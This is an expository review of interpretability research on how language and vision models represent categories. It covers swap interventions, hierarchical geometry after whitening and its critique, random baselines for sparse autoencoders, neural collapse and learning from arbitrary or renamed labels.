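Swapping and deleting both create vectors that the model might never produce itself. A change in the output may then show how the model responds to abnormal vectors rather than how it normally works. Grant and colleagues show how easily swapping can create such vectors. If a category's natural vectors fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also tested three common methods, including a form of distributed alignment search, and found that each moved vectors away from their natural distribution.

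Some shifts are harmless. If the next step of the computation multiplies the vector by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh,

and nothing changes. Other shifts activate parts of the network that natural inputs never reach. The five-word model can illustrate this with an additional rule: if both coordinates exceed 4, the answer is "flesh". None of the five words meets this condition, so the rule normally does nothing. Now let an experimenter test the false hypothesis that the first coordinate determines the answer. Giving hammer robin's first coordinate moves it from (1, 5) to (5, 5), which triggers the extra rule, and the answer changes from "steel" to "flesh". The experiment appears to confirm the hypothesis, although only the second coordinate matters for any real word.

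A control with random directions or arbitrary answer words does not exclude this possibility. Random changes may fail to trigger a dormant rule that a targeted change happens to trigger, especially if the search optimised the targeted change to produce a particular answer. Grant and colleagues also describe a more general objection by Sutter and colleagues, that a sufficiently powerful non-linear change of coordinates can align almost any hypothesis with a network. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed only a linear change, so that result does not apply directly to their study.

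Grant and colleagues do not treat divergence as proof that a finding is wrong, but they propose reducing it by adding a penalty during the search that keeps the altered vectors close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps, which makes it less likely that those swaps had depended on abnormal vectors. Rodriguez and colleagues used the same variant of the search, so the penalty could also be applied to their noun pairs. If the swaps still worked on penguins and bees, that would be stronger evidence that the models normally use the membership information that the search found.

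## Geometric patterns that meaningless categories also produce

A probe can extract category membership without revealing how a model arranges its categories. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed that category vectors meet at right angles in a pattern that follows the hierarchy of concepts, and they reported finding this pattern in two language models. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, then produced the same plots from lists of unrelated words. The plots are therefore weak evidence for the proposed arrangement, but some of Park and colleagues' other results don't depend on them.

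### The proposed arrangement

The proposal concerns the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word). By then the model has condensed the preceding text x into a vector λ(x). It also has a fixed vector γ(y), called the unembedding, for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)),

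where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

These probabilities leave the angles between unembeddings open. Multiply every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every λ(x) by the inverse of A's transpose, and all the products λ(x) · γ(y) stay the same, as does everything the model outputs. The angle between "dog" and "cat" may change a great deal. Anyone who wants to interpret such angles therefore has to choose coordinates first. Park and colleagues use whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives the vocabulary equal variance in all directions and no correlation between them:

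g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄),

where γ̄ is the average unembedding and Cov(γ) the covariance matrix. They justify the choice by earlier work in which whitening made concepts that can vary independently, such as the sex of a subject and the language of a text, roughly perpendicular.

Each category w has a set Y(w) of tokens that belong to it, and a category z falls under w if Y(z) is a subset of Y(w). A vector ℓ_w represents the category if adding it to the context vector makes w's tokens more likely and changes nothing else, including the relative probabilities of tokens within the category. Adding ℓ_w shifts the log odds between two tokens by

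ℓ_w · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

For two animals, a push towards "animal" must leave the odds alone, so the shift is zero. For an animal and a non-animal it must be positive. With a suitable origin, it follows that

ℓ_w · g(y) = b_w if y belongs to w, and 0 if it does not,

for some positive constant b_w. The product then works as a test of membership.

If such vectors exist for a broad category w and a narrower category z, Park and colleagues prove that

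ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0.

The step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the "animal" vector, because adding the "animal" vector must not favour mammals over other animals. For the same reason, the step from "plant" to "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "bird" to "mammal". The vectors for alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope (a flat-sided figure), in this case a triangle. The tokens of each category should cluster at its corner.

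These definitions don't require a category to make sense. Any set of tokens can serve as Y(w), even {dog, sandwich, running}, which Park and colleagues mention as an unnatural example. The mathematics describes what follows if a set has a vector of the required kind, but we can only find out which sets have one by measurement.

### Measurements on WordNet

Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet and tested them on Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B. They estimated each category's vector by linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction u and then sets its length:

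u = Cov(g_w)⁻¹ E(g_w), rescaled to length 1,

ℓ_w = (u · E(g_w)) u.

Here E(g_w) is the average vector of the category's tokens and Cov(g_w) is their covariance. The formula gives more weight to directions along which the category's members differ little. Because a category has far fewer tokens than the space has dimensions, the covariance needs a statistical correction before one can invert it.

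To test whether a category's vector, ℓ_w, identifies its members, the researchers estimated it from 70% of the category's tokens and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where members should score 1 and other tokens 0. The tokens used for the estimate average exactly 1 by construction, so only the held-out ones are informative. These scored close to 1, and random tokens scored close to 0. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to 0. It was no longer close to 0 when the researchers centred the unembeddings without whitening them.

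They also calculated how the model's log odds change when the difference between two broad categories, scaled to length 1, is added to the context vector. The table gives means and standard deviations over pairs of tokens.

| Vector added | Shift in its own contrast | Narrower contrast | Shift in the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal or reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
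| Fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal or food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete or player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the results fit the theory, since a push from plants towards animals hardly raises the odds of reptiles over mammals. Individual pairs of tokens fit less well. The definition requires that the odds stay the same for every pair, but a shift of one standard deviation, which is 1.2 in the log odds, multiplies them by 3.3.

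### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues ran the published code, with its original settings, on their own word lists. One set contained words for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Another had five nonsense categories of roughly 100 words each, the first beginning with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

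The nonsense categories formed polytopes, as the animal categories had. They also reproduced the two-dimensional plots that Park and colleagues had used to illustrate the right angles between "animal" and its subcategories. Golechha and colleagues then used the animal lists again but replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones, and the polytopes and right angles still appeared. The abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes the original findings as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

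Golechha and colleagues used emotion words as a case where the vectors should not be perpendicular. Joy and sadness are opposites, so they expected words for joy to have negative values along the sadness vector, but the values clustered around zero. That expectation is debatable because words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts, which is probably why Grand and colleagues had to subtract "small" from "large" before size became visible. The comparison also tests a different relation from the one in the theorem, because neither emotion falls under the other. If two category vectors s and j are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between s and s − j is 0.71, not 0.

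A reader commented on the post that the published code for the flat plots seems to draw the vertical axis as the part of the "mammal" vector that remains after removing its component along "animal". If so, the axes are perpendicular whatever the data. The mammals were also used to estimate both vectors, so they would appear in the upper right corner of the plot for any pair of nested lists.

### Why almost everything becomes perpendicular

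Golechha and colleagues explain the result with a vocabulary of six letters in a space of six dimensions. They suppose that whitening has made the six vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. They then invent a category, "blegg", that contains a, b and c, and treat each of the three letters as a subcategory. If the vector for "blegg" is the mean of its members,

p = (a + b + c)/3,

then p · a = 1/3 and p · p = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, so

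p · (a − p) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The right angle appears exactly as the theorem predicts, although "blegg" means nothing. The post uses the sum a + b + c instead of the mean, which makes the inner product 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 0. The example therefore works only with the mean, which is also closer to what Park and colleagues estimate.

The starting assumption that the six vectors are all perpendicular is also slightly wrong, because whitening first subtracts the average vector, which makes them add up to zero. Each pair then has a cosine of −1/5. The conclusion still holds, because p · a and p · p are both 0.2.

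In a real model, the tokens far outnumber the dimensions, and the right angles are only approximate. Golechha and colleagues point out that the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.022, which corresponds to an angle little more than one degree away from a right angle.

Gemma's unembeddings aren't random, but whitening imposes the same typical cosine on them. If k whitened vectors in n dimensions all have the same length, the root mean square of their pairwise cosines is

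√((k − n) / (n(k − 1))),

however the vectors were arranged beforehand. (This formula follows from the definition of whitening and is not in either paper.) With Gemma's vocabulary it again gives 0.022. Real unembeddings differ in length, so the figure is approximate, but most pairs of tokens must be close to perpendicular.

Averaging unrelated tokens can produce a convincing plot of meaningless categories. After whitening, a typical token in Gemma has a length of √2,048, or about 45, and the vocabulary has a standard deviation of 1 along every direction. If 100 unrelated tokens are treated as perpendicular vectors of length 45, their average has a length of 45/√100 = 4.5. Each of the 100 tokens has a value of about 4.5 along the direction of this average, give or take 1, because it contributed to the average. All other tokens have values around 0, give or take 1. The meaningless category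 is therefore clearly separated from the rest of the vocabulary, and plotting three such categories gives a triangle with a cluster of tokens at each corner.

New tokens reveal the difference. A further word from the same nonsense list had no part in the average, so its value is around 0. In a real category, the members resemble one another slightly, and over 100 members a slight resemblance adds up. If their pairwise cosines average c, the value for a new member, as a fraction of the value for the original members, is about

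100c / (1 + 99c).

With c = 0.1 this is 0.92, and even with c = 0.02 it is 0.67. Genuine categories can therefore have nearly perpendicular tokens, but distinguishing them from meaningless categories requires held-out tokens.

Each category would almost certainly be a corner of its polytope even if the vectors were random. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with no negative weights, so three points normally give a triangle and four a tetrahedron. On a line, a third random point falls between two others a third of the time. In 2,048 dimensions, a fourth random point can fall inside the triangle formed by three others only if it lands exactly in the triangle's plane, which has probability zero. The same is true when a random point is added to any set of up to 2,048 points, because their hull is flat in at least one direction. Golechha and colleagues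 cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi to show that there would have to be something like 2^1024/2048 categories before one was likely to fall inside the hull of the rest. Finding that every category is a corner is therefore no evidence of anything the model has learned.

### What survives the controls

The 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, includes controls relevant to this challenge. In one, they pair each category with a randomly chosen "parent". The cosine is then far from 0, which they take as a sign that the right angles are not just a by-product of high dimension. But we would expect the same result from high dimension alone. If a category z and a random category r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between r and the step z − r is −0.71. So the control shows that the formula doesn't give a right angle for every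 pair of categories, but it cannot show that nested categories need meaning to produce one.

Their other control is more informative. They shuffle the unembeddings among the tokens, which turns every WordNet category into a nonsense category of the same size and keeps the nesting intact. With all the tokens included, the shuffled hierarchy produces right angles as well. Park and colleagues explain why in an appendix. Let the child category have N_a tokens and the parent N_a + N_b, all nearly perpendicular and with the same squared length d. The product of the parent vector and the step to the child is then

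N_b d / (N_a + N_b)² − N_b d / (N_a + N_b)² = 0,

where the first term comes from the tokens they share and the second from the tokens that only the parent has. This is the "blegg" example with arbitrary numbers. On the full lists, then, the right angles can come from set inclusion alone.

They then estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the tokens, so that one category's tokens no longer fully included another's. The real hierarchy kept its right angles, while the shuffled hierarchy's cosines were around −0.2. They conclude that the right angles do reflect semantic structure.

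We would expect a value of about −0.2 if the tokens are nearly perpendicular. A parent vector estimated from one random sample contains a share of every token in that sample, and the child's sample includes only some of those tokens. A similar calculation to the one in the appendix shows that the cosine should be about −0.24 when the parent has twice as many tokens as the child and −0.14 when it has five times as many. Vectors for real categories don't show this effect because the members of a real category have something in common, so different samples of animals produce nearly the same "animal" vector.

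This means the right angle follows from the membership test. If every animal, including those left out of the estimate, has the same inner product with ℓ_animal, equal to the squared length of ℓ_animal, then so does the average of any group of animals. The difference between that average and ℓ_animal is therefore perpendicular to ℓ_animal. This is true for mammals, but also for animals whose names begin with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. So the right angle is evidence that "animal" is a coherent category in the space, but little evidence about whether the narrower category is one.

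Sibling categories also lose most of their similarity in the shuffled control. In the real space, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are clearly similar, as they should be if both contain an "animal" component. After shuffling, sibling vectors are nearly perpendicular, and only categories that share tokens remain similar.

| Result | WordNet categories | Meaningless categories |
|---|---|---|
| Categories form the corners of a polytope | Yes | Yes |
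| Cosine of parent and step to child, all tokens | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Cosine of parent and step to child, separate 70% samples | Near 0 | About −0.2 |
| Held-out tokens on the membership scale | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine of sibling categories | Substantial | Near 0 |

Golechha and colleagues are right to call the first two rows "trivially true", but the phrase doesn't fit the other three, where meaningless categories give a plainly different result.

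Park and colleagues did not repeat the log-odds calculation with shuffled categories, and they used vectors estimated from all the tokens, with none held out. The small shifts in the narrower contrasts are similar to what unrelated tokens would produce. Since the whitened vocabulary has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the difference between two unrelated tokens along a random direction averages 0 with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The published values for mammals and reptiles are −0.06 ± 1.22. The large shifts are harder to judge because the shift expected by chance depends on the size of the categories. Two meaningless categories of 100 tokens each would show a shift of about 6.4 along the difference of their averages, more than the 5.1 for plants and animals, while two categories of 500 would show 2.9. (These estimates are not from the paper.) The calculation also doesn't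 show how the model processes text, because each shift is a product of fixed vectors and is the same in every context.

The evidence that remains after the shuffle suggests real categories, but general similarity could also explain it. Members of a category resemble one another, and so do members of neighbouring categories. Nava and Wyart develop this explanation by assuming that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet. They then derive the eigenvectors of the resulting co-occurrence table for a symmetrical tree. Swapping the two branches below any node leaves the table unchanged, so the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each either depends only on a word's depth in the tree or contrasts the two branches below a single node. They prove that among the leading contrasts, those higher in the tree carry at least as much weight as those lower down.

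Their example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. They fit the co-occurrence value at distance d as

f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d).

This formula gives a weight of 2.7 to the contrast between plants and animals and 1.8 to each of the contrasts below it, flower against tree and bird against fish. The main patterns in both word2vec and Gemma's unembeddings follow this order. The calculation uses only the similarities among the chosen words. It doesn't start by averaging the animals, as a polytope plot does, so it cannot separate them from the plants merely because someone listed them together. Nava and Wyart describe the hierarchical geometry as "real and robust", but argue that it can arise without a mechanism devoted to hierarchy.

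All of this concerns the final layer and categories whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies intermediate layers and includes multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category of baseball players.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Untrained networks pose a similar problem for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts without naming them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a model's internal vector h as a sum of a few learned vectors:

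h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m,

with nearly all the coefficients equal to zero. Each term is a latent. To label a latent, researchers show a language model the passages in which its coefficient is large and have it write a description. They then test whether the description predicts where else the latent is active. A high score looks like evidence that the autoencoder has found a concept the model learned.

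Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to networks that had learned little or nothing. They used the Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

- the trained model;
- a copy with every parameter replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals in each weight matrix;
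- a similar copy that keeps the trained embeddings and unembeddings;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control that runs the trained model on noise, with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the vectors had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description of each latent and tested it. In the main test, the model received passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks matched the description.

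In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. On standard measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors, the randomised networks were also closer to the trained one than to the control. The score gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which trained networks did better, one on single-layer transformers and another on transformers trained on chess games.

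The noise control suggests that the scores depend on each token entering the network with the same vector every time. Even a random network then gives "raven" a recognisable vector. An autoencoder can devote a latent to it, and the description "the word raven" will predict that latent's activity very well, so the score will be high. Arbitrary codes for words did well in the part-of-speech comparison by Pimentel and colleagues for much the same reason. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve, or even amplify, sparse patterns already present in text, but they leave the mechanism open.

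They did find a measure that separates the networks. For each latent, let p_t be the share of its total activity that falls on token t, counted over the passages where it is most active. The entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

is zero if the latent responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones, it tended to be lower and did not rise. Their latents mostly tracked one token or a few.

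The noise control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy doesn't prove that a latent encodes a concept. A latent for birds would need both to respond to many different tokens and to have a description that predicts them, so neither measure is sufficient alone. Autoencoders may still find learned categories in trained models, and Heap and colleagues say that some latents clearly do come from learned computation, but the experiment shows that this can't be inferred from a high average score. They recommend that researchers routinely include randomised baselines, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes that kind of comparison.

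### Random words as descriptions of images

An earlier case involves CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of prompts such as "a photo of a robin" and chooses the closest. The DCLIP method adds descriptions written by a GPT language model, for instance that the bird has a red breast. This raised accuracy, which seemed to show that CLIP was using the described properties to recognise the class.

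*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced DCLIP's class descriptions with random words and strings of characters, and the resulting method, WaffleCLIP, matched DCLIP's performance. The gain from the descriptions is therefore not evidence that their content matters. It may arise because averaging several versions of a prompt gives a steadier vector, whatever the added words mean.

The control kept the class names, so CLIP could still match a picture of a robin to the word "robin". Testing whether CLIP associates names with the right images would require replacing the names too. The meaning of some added words also mattered. Prompts that included a broader concept that applied to the classes as a group often improved accuracy further, particularly where class names were generic or ambiguous. For example, "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete, and a random string doesn't indicate which.

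## What models learn when labels carry no meaning

Training a model from the start with arbitrary symbols as labels is a stricter test than WaffleCLIP's. If the model's embeddings still come to reflect categories, that structure must come from the inputs or from how the labels are paired with them, because the symbols contain none.

### One-hot labels and neural collapse

Ordinary classifiers already learn from arbitrary symbols. The usual training label is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for the correct class and 0 everywhere else. With eight classes of coloured shapes, "red circle" might be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and "red square" (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, so the label for "red circle" is no closer to the label for "red square" than to that for "blue star".

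Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that networks trained for long enough on such labels end up with equally uninformative spacing in their last layer. They called this neural collapse. It develops after the network has learned to classify all its training examples correctly. The vectors for examples with the same label converge on a single point, and the K class averages, measured from the overall average, spread out until every pair has the same cosine:

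cos(μ_i − μ̄, μ_j − μ̄) = −1/(K − 1).

For eight classes this is −0.14. An image classifier in this state places cars as far from trucks as from dogs.

The standard explanation of collapse assumes that training can set each example's last-layer vector to anything, so the loss depends on the labels but not on the inputs. Separating the classes lowers the loss, and because every pair of classes is treated alike, all the separations come out equal. The vectors should therefore collapse into tight, evenly spaced clusters even if the labels are random. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites a random-label experiment by Zhu and colleagues that supports this prediction. Such clusters are therefore no evidence that the labels correspond to real categories.

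### Fine structure under coarse labels

Yang and colleagues doubted that labels alone determine the final arrangement. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs without regard to meaning, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. They then trained an image network, ResNet-18, on the merged labels.

Early in training, the last-layer vectors formed clusters that matched the original ten classes. Later the vectors collapsed into five clusters, as the theory predicts, but each cluster still contained two smaller ones. Aeroplanes and dogs were still distinguishable after 1,000 passes through the data.

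To measure how much of the original classification remained, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to split each merged class in two. They trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups and tested it on new photographs. It was right more than 93% of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on the original labels. The clusters had no names, so the researchers tried the possible matches between clusters and original classes and reported the best result.

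They also did the reverse, splitting each original class at random into two labels, so the network had to learn a distinction with no basis in the photographs. The vectors first formed 10 clusters instead of 20, and the two halves of a class were still relatively close at the end of training.

The surviving structure follows visual similarity. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on the official broad categories of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, bicycles and motorcycles remained mixed within their category but separate from buses and trains. Merging classes at random, which grouped less similar ones, left the original classes easier to tell apart. The effect also depends on the network's design, since it appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.

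### An early semantic phase in small language models

A similar puzzle arises in language models. A long passage seldom occurs twice, so training usually pairs it with just one next word, which amounts to a one-hot label. Neural collapse would predict that passages with different next words end up equally far apart, whatever they are about. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examined this conflict by training small transformers on artificial languages with known categories.

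The simplest language combines two colours and four shapes into eight labels, with 100 examples of each. Each example consists of a unique identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variety of shape such as "small circle". The model has to predict the label, here RED_CIRCLE. It never receives "red" or "circle" as a separate input, and the one-hot vector for RED_CIRCLE is unrelated to the one for RED_SQUARE.

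To follow the geometry during training, the researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two spaces by correlating their tables of pairwise similarities. They computed the inner product of the model's last-layer vectors for every pair of examples and correlated the results with two ideal tables:

| Pair of examples | Semantic table | Collapsed table |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour and same shape | 2 | 1 |
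| Same colour or same shape, but not both | 1 | 0 |
| Neither in common | 0 | 0 |

The correlation with the semantic table rose early, approaching 1 in some models, and then declined, while the correlation with the collapsed table kept rising throughout training. In the largest model, with eight layers and 64 dimensions, the vectors reflected shared colours and shapes after 30 passes through the data. After 10,000 passes, they were much closer to the collapsed pattern.

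The semantic correlation needs careful reading because both ideal tables give their highest value to pairs with the same label. The proportions of the three kinds of pair imply a correlation of about 0.71 between the tables (this figure is not in the paper), so a fully collapsed model would still score about 0.71 against the semantic table. To account for this overlap, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis without the same-label pairs. The remaining correlation also rose early and fell later, so the early peak did not come only from same-label examples clustering together.

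Larger models showed both phases more strongly. If the semantic structure had appeared only because a model had too few dimensions to keep eight classes equally far apart, it should have been weakest in the large models. Some small models did have too few, since a four-dimensional space can hold at most five equidistant points.

Two more complex languages gave broadly similar results. In the first, the categories of a sentence's subject and verb together determined its object, and some categories were much more common than others. In the second, the relevant word depended on the sentence's tree structure, and the semantic groups were still faintly visible after 10,000 passes, especially in models with only 8 or 16 dimensions.

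### How shared inputs relate arbitrary labels

Zhao and colleagues explain the early phase with a simpler model that adds up a learned vector for each part of the input and scales the sum to length 1. Suppose that each label has m examples and a fixed output vector, and that the initial predictions are nearly uniform. They prove that the first training step moves a red circle's vector towards the output vectors of the labels with approximately these relative weights:

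- 1 + 2m for its own label;
- m for each label that shares its colour or its shape;
- 0 for each label that shares neither.

With five examples per label, as in one simulation, the weights are 11, 5 and 0. This is because every red example adjusts the same vector for "red". When training on red squares moves that vector towards their label, red circles move too, because they contain the same vector. In the full language, "dark red" and "light red" are different inputs, but they occur with the same four labels, so training moves them in similar directions.

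The later collapse is possible because each identification number belongs to a single example, so the model can eventually adjust that example's vector without affecting the others. In the simple model, the collapsed arrangement then has the lowest possible loss, provided the vectors are scaled to length 1. Without that scaling, the semantic structure remains at the end of training.

The label names in this experiment are arbitrary, but the labels are assigned to examples exactly according to colour and shape. If the experimenters had regrouped the 800 examples at random, "dark red" would have occurred about equally often with all eight labels, and nothing in the training task would have linked it to "light red".

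It is unclear how far large language models go through the second phase. They are normally trained on most of their text only once, whereas these models were trained on the same examples 10,000 times. Real text also contains short contexts that recur with different next words, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether semantic structure comes from those contexts.

### A small table of words and contexts

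Zhao and Thrampoulidis base their account on recurring contexts, using a table that records which words ever follow which contexts. A table with four words is small enough to work through. It lists contexts as rows to save space.

| Context | raven | robin | hammer | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She fed the" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "The nest belonged to a" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "The toolbox held a" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
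| "He bought a steel" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Poe wrote a poem about a" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The red breast belonged to a" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "He drove in the nail with a" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "She cut the plank with a" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting each context's average gives "She fed the" a value of ½ for the two birds and −½ for the two tools. "Poe wrote a poem about a" becomes ¾ for the raven and −¼ for the others. A singular value decomposition then splits the table into independent patterns, each with a strength called its singular value.

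The strongest pattern has the value ½ for each bird and −½ for each tool, with a singular value of √5, or about 2.24. The other two contrast raven with robin and hammer with saw, and each has a singular value of 1. Scaling each pattern by the square root of its singular value, as for word2vec, gives cosines of 0.06 between the birds, 0.06 between the tools and −0.53 between any bird and any tool. The birds and tools separate even though the calculation uses no category labels.

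Deleting the first four contexts leaves every context with only one possible next word. All three patterns then have a singular value of 1, and every pair of words has a cosine of −⅓. This is the arrangement of neural collapse, where the cosine is −1/(K − 1) for K classes, here with K = 4. In this table, the difference between birds and tools comes only from the shared contexts.

Stronger patterns also develop earlier. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, with squared error as the loss and small starting values, the time a pattern takes to appear in training is inversely proportional to its singular value. The contrast between birds and tools would take about 45% as long to appear as the contrast between raven and robin. The proof does not cover the loss that language models normally use, but a two-layer transformer trained with that loss learned in a similar order. It distinguished animals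 from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned narrower groups, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

In two collections of real text, with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts, most individual patterns had no clear interpretation. Zhao and Thrampoulidis obtained recognisable groups, including past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers, by combining the signs of a word's values on the five to seven strongest patterns. Five signs define 32 possible groups, and people judged by eye which ones were meaningful, so the examples show that such groups exist but not how common they are. Many of the groups are grammatical, as one would expect from contexts of two to six words.

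*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) adds a further stage to the learning order. In models with small starting values, a word's embedding first reflects which words tend to be the correct prediction when that word is in the context, and later reflects its combinations with other words there. In an addition task, the embeddings of numbers first formed a line in order of size and later also separated odd from even. Statistics computed directly from the data already showed both arrangements. Statistics from real text likewise placed the weekdays in a cycle and grouped related nouns.

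### Training on renamed words

If shared contexts determine the geometry, what the words are called should not matter. Changing "raven" to "dax" and "hammer" to "wug" throughout the table leaves every number in it unchanged. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, tested a version of this on full language models by consistently replacing each content word in a collection of simple English stories with its own invented word. This renaming preserves each word's frequency, its co-occurrence with other words and the grammar of the sentences.

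The experiment was part of a comparison between language models and the brain. Parra used brain scans of six people reading 243 sentences. He fitted a linear model to predict the brain responses from a language model's internal vectors, then correlated its predictions for other sentences with the actual responses. Averaged over all layers, the correlation was 0.122 for models trained on the original stories, 0.069 for models trained on Python code and 0.064 for untrained models. Only the advantage of stories over code was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Seeing the words in training was evidently not enough to raise the correlation much, because the Python code contained 98% of the distinct words in the test sentences and the models trained on it still scored close to the untrained ones.

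For the renaming test, Parra trained three models on the original stories and three on the renamed ones, each on 500 million tokens, and averaged the scores of three layers. The average was 0.107 for the original words and 0.115 for the invented ones (p = 0.12). He warns that this is not a test of equivalence. The experiment failed to detect a difference, but that doesn't show that any difference is too small to matter. An equivalence test would set a margin in advance and check whether the difference falls within it.

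In a companion experiment, Parra trained models on stories in which he had replaced each occurrence of a content word with a random word of the same part of speech, and on stories in which he had shuffled the word order within sentences.

| Training stories | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.107 |
| Every content word consistently renamed | 0.115 |
| Word order shuffled | about 0.103 |
| Content words replaced at random | about 0.100 |
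| Shuffled and replaced at random | 0.096 |

Random replacement breaks up the patterns that the co-occurrence account relies on. For example, the word "raven" becomes as likely as "hammer" to appear in a sentence about driving in a nail. Yet the score fell by only about 0.007, which was not statistically significant and is no larger than the difference after renaming. The measure therefore seems to depend only weakly on which content words occur together. Much of the models' score may come from grammar, function words or sentence position, all of which renaming leaves unchanged.

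The interpretation also depends on the test sentences. If they remained in ordinary English, a model trained on invented words had never seen their content words in use, so its score could not have come from anything it learned about them. The experiment supports the claim that familiar word forms are unnecessary for this level of brain alignment, but it cannot show that patterns of use are sufficient or that the renamed models formed the same categories. Comparing the similarity between "dax" and "wug" with that between "raven" and "hammer" would directly test whether the categories match.

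### Geometry redrawn by a prompt

Patterns of use can also change within a single prompt. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told language models that the calendar had been redefined and gave them a scrambled order of the weekdays. The spelling of the names and what the models had learned about them in training stayed the same, but the prompt contained new relations between them.

The researchers recorded each model's internal vector at the end of the prompt, just before it answered, and averaged it over many questions about the same day. They then used RSA to compare the distances among the seven averages with distances around a ring. If i and j are the positions of two days in a cycle of N days, their distance around the ring is

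min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|).

In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.87 for the scrambled order and −0.03 for the ordinary one, averaged over ten scrambles.

A high score might mean only that the analysts had renamed points in a fixed arrangement. David and Fomin therefore compared the same days under two prompts.

| Prompt | Correlation with scrambled order | Correlation with ordinary order |
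|---|---|---|
| Scrambled order | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| Ordinary order | −0.10 | 0.87 |

A fixed set of distances would have matched both orders equally well under either prompt. The reversal shows that the distances themselves changed.

The researchers also compared the distances under the scrambled prompt with all 5,040 possible orders of the seven days. The paper reports that 15 orders, including the imposed one, tied for the best fit. Fourteen of these are the same ring, started from any of the seven days and read in either direction. The fifteenth is puzzling, because another ring that fitted equally well would add 14 orders, making 28. David and Fomin may have counted the imposed order twice. Either way, the distances show which days are next to each other but not which day comes first.

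Some questions asked which day came a certain number of steps after another, so the vectors might have reflected the answer the model was about to give. But when the prompt merely mentioned a day, the imposed order still correlated better than the ordinary one, by 0.52 in the Gemma model and 0.41 in a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

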